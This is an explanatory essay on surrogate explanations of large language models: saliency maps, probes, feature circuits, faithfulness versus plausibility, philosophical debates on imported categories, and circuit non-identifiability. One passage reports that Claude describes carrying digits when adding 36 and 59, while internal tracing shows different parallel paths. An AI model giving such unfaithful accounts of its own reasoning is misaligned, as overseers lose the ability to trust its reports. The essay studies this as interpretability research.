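# Surrogate explanations of large language models and the concepts they import

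## What a surrogate explanation is

A surrogate explanation of a large language model is a simpler object that stands in for the model when someone wants to know why it produced a particular output. It may be a passage with the influential words highlighted, a paragraph of reasons, a list of concepts or a diagram. People build surrogates because the model is too large for anyone to read, even the company that made it and can inspect every number inside. The explainer, which is the person or automatic method that builds the surrogate, has to choose what it will consist of, and many of the problems with surrogates begin with that choice.

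### From text to a prediction

A language model estimates which piece of text comes next, given the text so far, such as the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea back to statistical models that used only the last few words. Current models use a kind of neural network called the transformer, which can draw on a much longer stretch of text.

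Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a long list of numbers, its embedding. The lists then go through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the list at "is" can pick up something from "Dallas". The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time: it spreads the list over a larger set of units called neurons, passes their values through a simple nonlinear function, and folds the result back to the original length. Neither part overwrites what came before. Both add to it, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the rule as

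$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP at layer $i$, and $r^{(i)}$ is the running sum, called the residual stream, which starts from the embedding $r^{(0)}$. An activation is a list of numbers that represents the model's state at one layer and one token position. The residual stream and the values of the neurons inside an MLP are both activations.

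After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the model works as it should, "Austin" gets the highest probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Each step is easy to understand on its own, but there are a great many of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and each neuron takes a new value at every token.

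### Why having every weight is not enough

A few screens of code are enough to define a network and train it to recognise objects, and students learn to understand that code. Training sets millions of numbers, called weights, which then stay fixed and govern every step of the network's computation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the weights and the elementary operations together completely describe the network. Yet nobody given that description can say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

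Lillicrap and Kording think the missing ingredient is compactness. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. No one has found anything comparable for Go, where any short list of rules leaves out much of what a strong player needs. A network that plays Go well has to store what those rules leave out, and a network that has learned that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns hold them has to store those facts too. Lillicrap and Kording therefore doubt that a short description of such a network could also do the network's job. This is a conjecture, and it concerns descriptions of the whole network. They allow that a lossy account of something narrower, such as how people move their eyes, might still help with prediction, and most surrogates aim at something narrow.

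Some neurons respond to only one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. A dictionary of neurons would therefore explain less of a model than it would if each neuron stood for one thing.

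The usual explanation for this is superposition, which means that the model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in tiny networks that had to represent five made-up features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

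Suppose five features are represented by arrows of equal length in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. The arrows cannot all be perpendicular to one another, so the reading for one feature is affected by the others. A feature at full strength adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the reading for each of its two neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 to the readings for the other two. A cut-off that discards negative and small positive values removes this interference as long as only one feature is active at a time. If both neighbours of an inactive feature are at full strength, its reading is 0.62, which may be above the cut-off. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are rarely active. It works better in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Once the directions outnumber the neurons, at least some neurons must help represent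 several features.

How far this applies to real language models is less settled. Elhage and colleagues were unsure what would generalise from their toy networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, still class superposition as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough room for every feature. Neurons also now look more useful for explanation than they once did. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons account for nearly all of the model's preference for a verb that agrees with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, find that when a neuron is most active, its meaning is about as easy to pin down as that of the features researchers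 extract by machine learning, but that over its whole range of activity it has a mixture of meanings. A dictionary of neurons would therefore be reliable only for cases where the neurons are highly active.

### Surrogates and the choices they require

Neither the full set of weights nor a list of neurons explains a model adequately, so explainers use something simpler in the model's place. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines explanations generally as surrogate models, "simpler computational descriptions" built to answer chosen questions about a system. Because a surrogate is built for particular questions, one that shows which words in the prompt mattered may be no help to someone who wants to know what would happen if an internal state were changed.

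A surrogate always loses something of the model it explains. As Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, an explanation that matched the model completely would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, describe surrogates as compression into legible objects and argue that the abstractions that make them legible often come from the explainer. The last column of the table gives the explainer's main choice of abstraction for each kind of surrogate.

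| Kind of surrogate | What it compresses | What the reader sees | What the explainer must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The influence of the input on one output | The prompt, with a score or shade on each part | The parts that receive scores: tokens, words or whole sentences |
| Simple model fitted to answers | Many pairs of inputs and outputs | A short formula, rule list or decision tree | The variables that the formula or rules may mention |
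| Rationale | The computation behind one answer | A paragraph of reasons, in the model's own output | What counts as a reason or a step |
| Features | The activations at a given place in the model | A list of active features, usually with labels | The length of the list and the wording of the labels |
| Circuit | The route from a prompt to an output, or the parts behind a behaviour | A diagram of boxes and arrows | What counts as one box, and which boxes to leave out |
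| English description of activations | One or more activations | A phrase or a few sentences | The questions to ask, and the vocabulary of the answers |

Anyone who can type a question to a model can get a rationale. Features, circuits and descriptions of activations require access to the model's internals, and Barez and colleagues note that people outside the developer often lack this access. A rationale is also unusual because the model being explained writes it, so what counts as a reason depends partly on the person asking and partly on the human writing in the training data.

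Researchers who work with activations often use two tools. One is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen concept from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

To find that out, a researcher needs an intervention, which means deliberately changing an internal state and observing the output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a report on Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives an example using the Dallas prompt. Researchers found features for Texas that were active between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The swap is evidence that the model works out the state as a step toward the capital, whereas a probe for "Texas"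 could have shown only that the state can be read from the activations. The model may also reach "Austin" by other routes.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model arrived at its output. Readers can report whether an explanation convinces them, but they can't judge whether it is faithful, because a reader who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

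Measuring whether people make better decisions with an explanation does not show whether the explanation reflects what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with what the model computed.

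Because every simplification differs from the model somewhere, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. The degree depends on the test used. One test deletes the words that a saliency map marks as important and checks whether the output changes. Another counts how often a fitted model gives the same answer as the original. A surrogate may often match the original's answers but compute them differently, so calling an explanation faithful without naming the test tells readers very little.

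Simple arithmetic shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Asked how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. This is a correct account of addition, and few readers would question it. But when Anthropic researchers traced the model's internal features, they found parallel paths, including one that approximates the sum and another that determines its last digit. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do sums without such guidance.

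The tracing is also a surrogate, and Anthropic warns that it captures only a fraction of the computation and may contain artefacts of the tools. Kantamneni and Tegmark provide some independent evidence against the schoolbook story in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers along a helix, which they propose the models manipulate to add. Their account differs from Anthropic's and concerns different models, but it doesn't involve carrying either. The case against the schoolbook story is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular replacement.

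### How the field got here

Researchers tried to replace neural networks with something readable long before large language models existed. In the 1990s they extracted rules from small recurrent networks as finite-state automata, which are diagrams of a few states and the inputs that lead from one to the next. As networks grew in the 2010s, much of the work went into explaining one output at a time. Saliency maps for image classifiers appeared in the first half of the decade, followed by LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017. LIME and SHAP both score the parts of an input by their effect on a single prediction, and LIME does this using a small local surrogate.

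Rudin argues that when a prediction bears on bail or medical treatment, people should use a model simple enough to read instead of explaining a black box. A separate explanation can reproduce the black box's outputs while relying on different factors, and it leaves the user with two models to troubleshoot. Rudin reports that for records with meaningful variables, such as age and number of past crimes, the simple model is often just as accurate. The argument is strong for bail decisions but harder to act on for language models, because nobody has a short list of rules that can generate prose. Jacovi and Goldberg add that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Researchers had taken attention weights to be readable explanations, and later work cast doubt on that.

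Others looked for better units inside the network. Around 2020, researchers began to describe image networks as features joined into circuits, and the approach was later applied to language models. Features can be extracted with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild an activation from a few entries in a long learned list. According to Barez and colleagues, this was being done on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* then connected features into attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influenced which others on one prompt. The graphs describe a replacement model, a copy of the original model with more readable components in place of its MLPs. Other researchers train language models to translate activations into English.

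## The argument that explanations import the explainer's categories

Pafla and colleagues argue that an explainer brings categories to a surrogate, and that readers can mistake these categories for the model's own concepts. They call this difficulty an ontological obstacle. Ontology is the study of what exists and how it divides into things, and they worry that a usable explanation needs a division the model does not supply.

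Their argument has five steps:

1. People can use an explanation only if it rests on a few stable factors that they can change, check and discuss.
2. A language model's performance comes from structure spread over a great many dimensions, and nobody divided that structure into such factors.
3. The explainer therefore has to supply the categories, with their boundaries and labels.
4. Readers can take these for the model's own concepts.
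5. What needs explaining takes shape in what people do together, so anyone who looks for it inside the model is looking in the wrong place.

The fifth step does not depend on the other four. If it is right, even a surrogate built entirely from the model's own categories would miss what people wanted to understand.

The main example comes from Anthropic's work on the Dallas prompt. The tool used in that work returns many narrow features and sometimes splits what a person would regard as one concept, so the researchers sorted features by hand into groups called supernodes, one of which stood for the state of Texas. Step 3 describes this accurately, since someone had to decide that those features belonged together. But the researchers could not decide what effect the group would have on the model. Swapping it for a California group changed the model's answer, and a badly chosen group might not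 have done so.

### Smith's ontological wall and the inscription error

Pafla and colleagues take much of their vocabulary from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. According to Toribio's *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux* (1999), Smith sought an account of computation and the "aboutness" of mental states in *On the Origin of Objects* (1996) that would be neither circular nor reductive. A theorist who attempts this has already divided the situation into objects, properties and relations, and that division limits what the theorist can find. Smith calls this limit the ontological wall.

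The inscription error, which the summary on Corazzon's website lists among the book's ideas, is one form of this problem. A theorist writes assumptions onto a system, then reads them back off it "as if that constituted an independent empirical discovery or theoretical result". Smith accepts that theorists can't avoid dividing things up to some extent in advance, but the mistake is to treat those divisions as findings.

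drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) recounts an analogy from Smith's later book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that helps to separate the two. The number of islands in a group depends on how much detail one includes. Suppose a surveyor counts only outcrops larger than 100 square metres and finds fourteen. The surveyor chose the cut-off, but once it is chosen, the count depends on the geography. The surveyor would be wrong only to report that the group has fourteen islands regardless of the cut-off.

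A similar problem arises with probes. Suppose a researcher labels sentences "positive" or "negative" and trains a probe to tell them apart from a model's activations. The probe will sort every sentence into one of these two classes, even if the model draws five distinctions or none that resembles this one. Concluding that the model divides sentiment in two would therefore be an inscription error. The probe's accuracy on new sentences is still a real finding, because it could have been no better than chance. For any explanation, it helps to ask which parts of the result could have come out differently.

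Some explanation methods fix part of their results by definition. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, discuss layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method that defines the explanation of a prediction as a sum of terms, one for each dimension of the input. A user of the method will therefore always find that the inputs made separate contributions. Mattioli and colleagues add that most experiments in the paper introducing the method served to show how good the resulting pictures looked, which tests the pictures against people's expectations.

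### Categories that people wrote in and categories that models learned

The support for step 2 is largely historical. Early, symbolic AI applied logic to symbols meant to stand for things in the world. Brian Cantwell Smith says it assumed a world of "discrete, well-defined, mesoscale objects" with clear properties and relations. According to drossbucket, this failed for most problems because the world is mostly not like that. Neural networks for images start with pixels and pick out objects using weak correlations among huge numbers of variables. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes Smith's conclusion that seeing the world as discrete objects is "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise".

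Engineers gained performance by giving up hand-made categories. Pafla and colleagues conclude that research on model internals amounts to an attempt to restore those categories so that researchers can explain the performance.

The history shows that engineers did not put the categories in, but training may have done so. Language models are a special case for a reason found in Mitchell's essay: they learn about the world from human writing, which already divides it into concepts. While a network trained on pixels has to discover that there are objects, one trained on English is given the word "Texas" and many sentences that treat Texas as one thing. It would be surprising if none of its internal divisions matched those of the people who wrote the sentences. The 200 or so neurons that Arora and colleagues found behind subject–verb agreement are further evidence of a match, since grammarians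 had that category long before anyone trained a network.

Step 3 is therefore right that the explainer must choose categories, but choosing a category does not always mean importing it. Only some of the categories in an explanation are likely to be imported, and identifying them requires comparing human and machine concepts case by case.

### Do readers take the categories for the model's own?

The first three steps concern how people build explanations, so they cannot establish what readers believe. A passenger can plan a journey with an underground map while knowing that the real tunnels bend. Only observation can show whether readers of a labelled diagram are equally careful.

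Pafla and colleagues cite experiments in which people switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after seeing a persuasive explanation. These results are worrying, but they concern trust in answers. A person can trust an answer too much without having any opinion about where the highlighted units came from, or can take every label literally and still reject the answer. A more direct test of whether people take an explanation's categories for granted would show them a diagram of grouped features and ask whether the features could have been grouped differently.

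Few studies of explanations test them on readers. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez reports a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change to the input would have changed the output. Only 36 included a user study.

The evidence about specialists is better because they write down what they think they are looking for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) collect phrases from surveys of the field such as "the true, disentangled features" and "carving neural networks at their joints". They also discuss feature splitting, in which changing a sparse autoencoder's settings produces a longer list of finer features or a shorter list of coarser ones. Researchers often regard this as a fault in the method, a view that makes sense only if one of the lists is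 the right one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that others in the field are less concerned about it.

So some expert readers do think the categories in an explanation are the model's own. They are mistaken only if the model lacks those categories, and a realist would say it has them.

### Explanation as a shared activity

Step 5 comes from enactivism, the view that the basic unit of mind is a brain, a body and an environment acting together, and that objects and reasons arise in this activity. A standard example is a baseball fielder who catches a fly ball without calculating where it will land. The fielder watches the ball and adjusts each stride to keep it in a certain relation to the eye, which brings them to the right spot.

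Pafla and colleagues apply the idea to a waiting room. A patient with ticket 18 sees the screen call 7, 9, 31, 27 and 44. People start to argue and crowd the desk. An AI assistant announces that triage has overridden the normal order and lists factors such as stronger symptoms, but the arguments continue. Then a clerk explains that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will also be emergencies, that ticket 10 comes after them, and that a banner will show during any override. People sit down. For Pafla and colleagues, a queue exists only while people keep treating it as one, so the clerk's explanation worked by restoring the queue, which no report of the assistant's internal reasons could have done.

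But the clerk also gave people information: a cause, a number and the next ticket. Pafla and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that an assistant with a video feed and news of the accident might have said much the same, but hold that extra context helps only to the extent that it lets the system take part in the situation as the clerk does. This claim is hard to test because any information that restored the queue could count as participation.

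Many philosophers reject the underlying enactivist theory. Their best-known complaint is that it confuses what causes thinking with what thinking consists of. For example, a notebook may help someone remember without being part of the remembering. Enactivists answer that some things consist of a process over time. A stadium wave is just the coordinated movement of spectators standing and sitting in turn, so the spectators do not merely cause it, and each of them judges when to stand by watching that movement.

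This is reasonable to say about waves, and perhaps about queues, but it is harder to extend to a language model, where causes are easy to distinguish from constituents. Once the prompt is fixed, the weights determine the probabilities of the next token, regardless of who is reading. Other people's activity affects which prompts arrive and which outputs anyone cares about. Events in the waiting room explain why the queue fell apart, but a hospital that suspected the system of favouring certain patients would need to know why it called 31 before 18, and that depends on the system and the data it received.

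Even without a theory of embodied minds, we can still accept the weaker claim that what people are doing determines which question is worth asking. Pafla and colleagues themselves allow that surrogates can be valuable for analysis and debugging, but they object to using them as everyday explanations of open-ended chat.

### Toy models

All science simplifies, so a critic of surrogates has to explain why they are worse than other simplifications. Physicists explain Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, with a model in which molecules are infinitely small and never collide. Population geneticists assume infinitely large populations. Everyone knows that these toy models are false, but they still help people understand the world.

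Páez asks whether a surrogate, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree, can explain an opaque machine-learning model in the way that idealised models explain phenomena in science, and finds two differences. Scientists introduce some idealisations because the full calculation is currently too hard, and hope to remove them later. Nobody can improve a surrogate in this way because, as Rudin pointed out, a complete surrogate would be the model itself. Other idealisations keep only the factors that make a difference. Nobody can claim this of a surrogate either, because one can usually fit many equally accurate surrogates that rely on different variables, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

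Páez concludes that a toy surrogate's value lies in letting a particular group of people draw correct inferences about the model and act on them. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that idealised models provide understanding only "in an honorific sense". Páez sides with Catherine Elgin, who thinks that a falsehood can be "true enough" for a purpose.

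This defence of imported categories works well where the inputs already mean something to the user. In one of Páez's examples, Bastani and colleagues started with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees whose outputs are combined, that classified patients as at high or low risk of type II diabetes. They extracted a single decision tree from it. The tree was less accurate than the forest, but people who used it answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly than people who used a rule list. The tree could use diagnoses and prescriptions, which doctors already understood, because these were the forest's inputs.

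Páez restricts the account to models of this kind, and a language model is not one of them. Its inputs are tokens, and the things an explainer wants to mention, such as sarcasm or the state of Texas, are not input variables. The explainer therefore has to find something inside the model to attach the word to, which is the difficulty described in step 3. The explainer also needs to know when a toy model becomes unreliable. Physicists know that Boyle's law becomes unreliable when a gas is very dense or very cold. For most surrogates of language models, nobody has listed such conditions.

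### Realists and pragmatists

A realist about explanation believes there is a correct account of why a model gave its output, whether or not anyone has found it. A pragmatist judges an account by what people can do with it. Explanation methods often depend implicitly on one of these views, and even technically similar methods can differ in their assumptions. Mattioli and colleagues find four different sets of assumptions behind four saliency methods that all work by following gradients back through a network.

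The case for realism is stronger for neural networks than for many other subjects. A network is a definite program with fixed weights, and researchers can stop it at any point and change any number. Whether Claude carries the 1 when it adds 36 and 59 is a fact about Claude that does not depend on which categories an explainer prefers, and internal evidence can bear on it.

Evidence that rules out one explanation may still leave several others. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition. In biology, researchers can treat the firing of a nerve cell as one step in a larger mechanism, or they can explain the firing itself by the channels that open and close in the cell's membrane. Neither description is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention,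 and they expect different purposes to call for different decompositions.

Someone can be a realist about what happens when researchers intervene on a network and a pragmatist about the units in which they report it. For example, a description in terms of nerve cells and another in terms of membrane channels can both be true. But when two explanations predict different results from the same intervention, at most one is right, even if people find the other useful. Sometimes the available evidence is not enough to distinguish between them, which is the problem of identifiability.

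On this combined view, a category's source matters less than its record in prediction. An explainer may take the category "Texas" from an atlas and still have good grounds for attributing something like it to the model, provided that predictions relying on it could fail but keep succeeding.

### Would a fully explainable model be an expert system?

Cheng (2026) defends a much stronger conclusion in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. The argument relies on expert systems, the programs that dominated AI in the 1980s. Engineers built them by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into if-then rules.

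Cheng argues by contradiction that a large language model cannot be fully explained. A full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that described the model's behaviour on every input, which would be equivalent to an expert system. But expert systems have proved strictly weaker than language models, so the rules could not describe everything the model does. Cheng infers that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

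Cheng's argument shifts between two meanings of "expert system". In equating a full explanation with an expert system, Cheng uses the term for any readable set of rules, whoever or whatever produced it. In the appeal to history, the term covers only the systems that engineers managed to write after talking to specialists. The failure of those systems shows how little people could write down by hand, but it is not evidence about rules that nobody has written.

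Many rules that people can read were not dictated by a specialist. Jung and colleagues, whose work Páez describes, used an algorithm to derive a simple checklist from 165,000 cases for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The checklist used only age and previous failure to appear in court, yet it did about as well as random forests with 64 variables. The method was also competitive in 22 other domains. Letham and colleagues obtained if-then lists that predicted strokes nearly as well as opaque methods. These results refute the inference that anything with a rule description could have been written by hand. They do not suggest that a short list of rules could write prose, because they come from small problems with tidy variables.

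A language model also has a rule description, made up of its weights and elementary operations, but that description is too long to be useful as an explanation. Cheng therefore has to show why no shorter one could exist.

Cheng's reason is that knowledge of this kind consists of quantities that depend continuously on one another, while rules are discrete. Cook Ding is an extraordinarily skilled butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force already applied. Cheng first allows that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case, then claims that writing the knowledge down is impossible in principle. Only the second claim would support the argument, and it is doubtful. The planets all pull on one another continuously, yet a few lines of mathematics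 describe how. In a running language model, the weights stay fixed and each layer receives the results of the layers before it, so Cheng is wrong to describe the model as billions of parameters that all act on one another at once.

Cheng also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model cannot explain itself. The theorem concerns what certain formal systems can prove, and it does not prevent a program from producing a complete description of itself. Programmers have long written short programs that print their own source code.

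Even if a language model as a whole had no readable rule description, some of its valuable parts might. Subject–verb agreement is a valuable ability, and researchers have already traced most of it to a few neurons. Cheng accepts that local and approximate explanations have scientific and safety value, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing valuable can be explained.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, put a related idea on firmer ground. They prove that four things cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can read, and complete faithfulness to the model's behaviour. Since readability is difficult to define, they use length instead, on the grounds that nobody can read and remember an explanation that is too long. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

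$$L + |e| \geq \mathbb{E}[C(Y \mid X)]$$

Here $|e|$ is the length of a completely faithful explanation, and $L$ is the model's average surprisal on the correct output (the logarithm of its perplexity). $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces output $Y$ from input $X$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the inputs and outputs that occur in the environment.

The inequality holds because a completely faithful explanation can be used to compress the model's outputs. It lets a reader calculate the probability the model gives to any output, and so write outputs in a code that gives likely ones short names. The explanation and the coded output together form a program that produces the output, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest such program. If that program takes 1,000 bits on average and the coded output takes about 200, the model's average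 surprisal, a faithful explanation needs at least about 800.

But 800 bits is only a hundred characters of plain text. A program can always just print the answer, so $C(Y \mid X)$ cannot be much larger than the answer. Applied to one answer at a time, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than a typical answer, which for a chatbot may be a page. There are better reasons to expect a full account of a language model to be unreadable, such as the large number of facts that Lillicrap and Kording think such a network must store.

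Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up on complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given application. Such an explanation leaves out most of what the model does, but it can still describe those parts using the model's own categories. A proof that complete explanations must be long would therefore not show that short ones must import the explainer's categories.

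## The choices behind every surrogate, and how to test the result

Anyone who explains only part of what a model does has to say which part, or nobody can judge whether the explanation succeeds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a way to do this in which the explainer makes three choices, then finds the best explanation by fitting, much as a statistician fits a line to data. The title refers to a 2009 study in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions in the salmon's brain that predicted social emotions. A scan covers so many small regions that a few will match almost anything by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

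### Three choices and a score

The explainer first chooses a weighted set of questions about the model, called μ. Some questions are about the model's normal behavior, such as how often it refuses a certain kind of request. Others are about what it would do if someone changed an internal state. The explainer also chooses $\mathcal{E}$, the set of forms an explanation may take, such as all linear probes on one layer. The last choice is D, a measure of how far a surrogate's answer is from the true one.

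The risk of a candidate explanation $e$ is its average error over the questions:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here $q$ is a question drawn according to the weights in μ, and $\mathfrak{C}$ is the model together with the inputs of interest. The true answer is $q(\mathfrak{C})$, and the surrogate's answer is $S_e(q)$. The best explanation is the member of $\mathcal{E}$ with the lowest risk.

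Researchers who use familiar methods make these choices too, usually without stating them. Someone training a probe asks which label goes with each activation, allows only simple classifiers as answers, and measures error by counting the wrong labels. Someone looking for a circuit asks what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is switched off, allows only sub-networks as answers, and often measures error with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions.

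The explainer chooses μ, $\mathcal{E}$ and D, but once these are fixed, the model determines which explanation scores best. Imported categories enter mostly through $\mathcal{E}$, the set of candidate explanations, as the two labels did in the sentiment probe. An explainer can choose all three so that a favourite explanation wins. The only safeguard is to disclose the choices, so that readers can treat a short list of candidates as an assumption.

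### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Estimation error comes from limited data. Nobody can run a model on every input, so researchers estimate the risk from a sample, and a different sample might lead them to a different surrogate. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that one popular method of locating circuits returned different circuits when only the people's names in the prompts changed. Larger samples reduce this error.

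They do not help with poor fit, where even the best member of $\mathcal{E}$ performs poorly. If the models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied represent numbers along a helix, a researcher who admits only single directions will miss the periodic part, however many numbers the experiment includes. The risk that remains with the best candidate measures how serious this problem is, so it is worth reporting.

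Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations tie for the lowest risk, even if the researcher can ask every question in μ on every input. A realist who wants to know the one algorithm that a network follows therefore needs an identifiable task, where only one explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore. Ties can arise from underspecification, when $\mathcal{E}$ is so flexible that many of its members fit, and the usual remedy is to admit fewer forms. Ties can also arise from overdetermination, when the model has several routes to the same output, each sufficient by itself. The main remedy in that case is to add questions to μ.

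An explainer can avoid all of these problems and still not measure what people use it to explain. For example, people cite a probe's accuracy as evidence that the model uses a concept, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the model uses it.

### Two pathways to one output

A model with one input and two internal nodes is enough to show overdetermination. The input X is 0 or 1. Nodes A and B each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, and 0 otherwise. Y therefore always equals X, and either node alone could have produced this result.

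Suppose the admissible explanations are circuits containing A, B, both or neither. The researcher turns a circuit into a surrogate by holding every node outside it at 0. If the surrogate only has to predict the model's output without interventions, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all work perfectly. With B held at 0, for instance, Y equals A, which equals X. Only the empty circuit fails, because it always outputs 0.

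Many researchers would now choose the simplest explanation. That eliminates {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B}, which are equally simple. Swapping A and B doesn't change the model, so researchers can't choose between them using any preference that treats the two nodes alike.

We can break the tie by asking four more questions: what does the model output if we set A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 or B to 1? Suppose X is 1 half the time and all five questions count equally. Changing a node outside a surrogate's circuit doesn't affect the surrogate's output. A surrogate's error is the share of inputs on which its output is wrong.

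| Question | True output | Output of {A} | Error of {A} | Output of {B} | Error of {B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | X | X | 0 | X | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | 0.5 | X | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | X | 0.5 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Each one-node circuit has a risk of (0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.2. The pair gets every answer right, so its risk is 0.

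Choosing the simplest circuit ruled out the only one consistent with the answers to the extra questions. An engineer who trusted {A} would disable A to stop the output, but the output would continue through B. Simplicity is a reasonable tiebreaker between explanations that agree on everything anyone wants to know, but applying it sooner can discard a working part of the mechanism.

The figure of 0.2 depends on the weights, but the pair would still be the best choice under any positive weights for all five questions. Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that answer them all correctly, so a researcher cannot make a task identifiable by asking fewer questions.

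Setting A to 1 when X is 0 gives the node the value it would have had on a different input. This is an interchange intervention, as was the swap of Texas for California in the Dallas prompt. Such swaps are a stricter test than switching parts off, but two incompatible explanations may still predict their results equally well. The example was also small enough to show which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations. In a large network, some routes may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody has a general method for finding the interventions that would reveal them.

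### Ties in real networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each could be read as a set of logical steps in 535.8 different ways on average. They also started from algorithms that compute XOR, looked for parts of the network that matched, and found 159 perfect matches. Preferring small or sparse explanations still left more than one. But XOR is a simple task, and a network trained on a harder one might allow fewer explanations.

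Chen and colleagues looked for different circuits that scored equally well in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The task was to finish sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. They searched repeatedly and penalised each search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both scored 100%. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those that either circuit used. Across twenty searches, only 11 of 7,382 connections appeared every time. Twenty searches without the penalty shared only 20 of 6,560 connections, so the penalty was not the main reason for the small overlap.

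Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no single mechanism to find, although they also found that a circuit of just 11 shared connections was more than 90% accurate, which seems to suggest a core mechanism. But when they divided the prompts by the order in which the names appeared, they found sparse circuits for each order that worked well without the three connections that had looked most important. Whether GPT-2 has a core mechanism for this task therefore depends partly on which prompts the researcher counts as one task.

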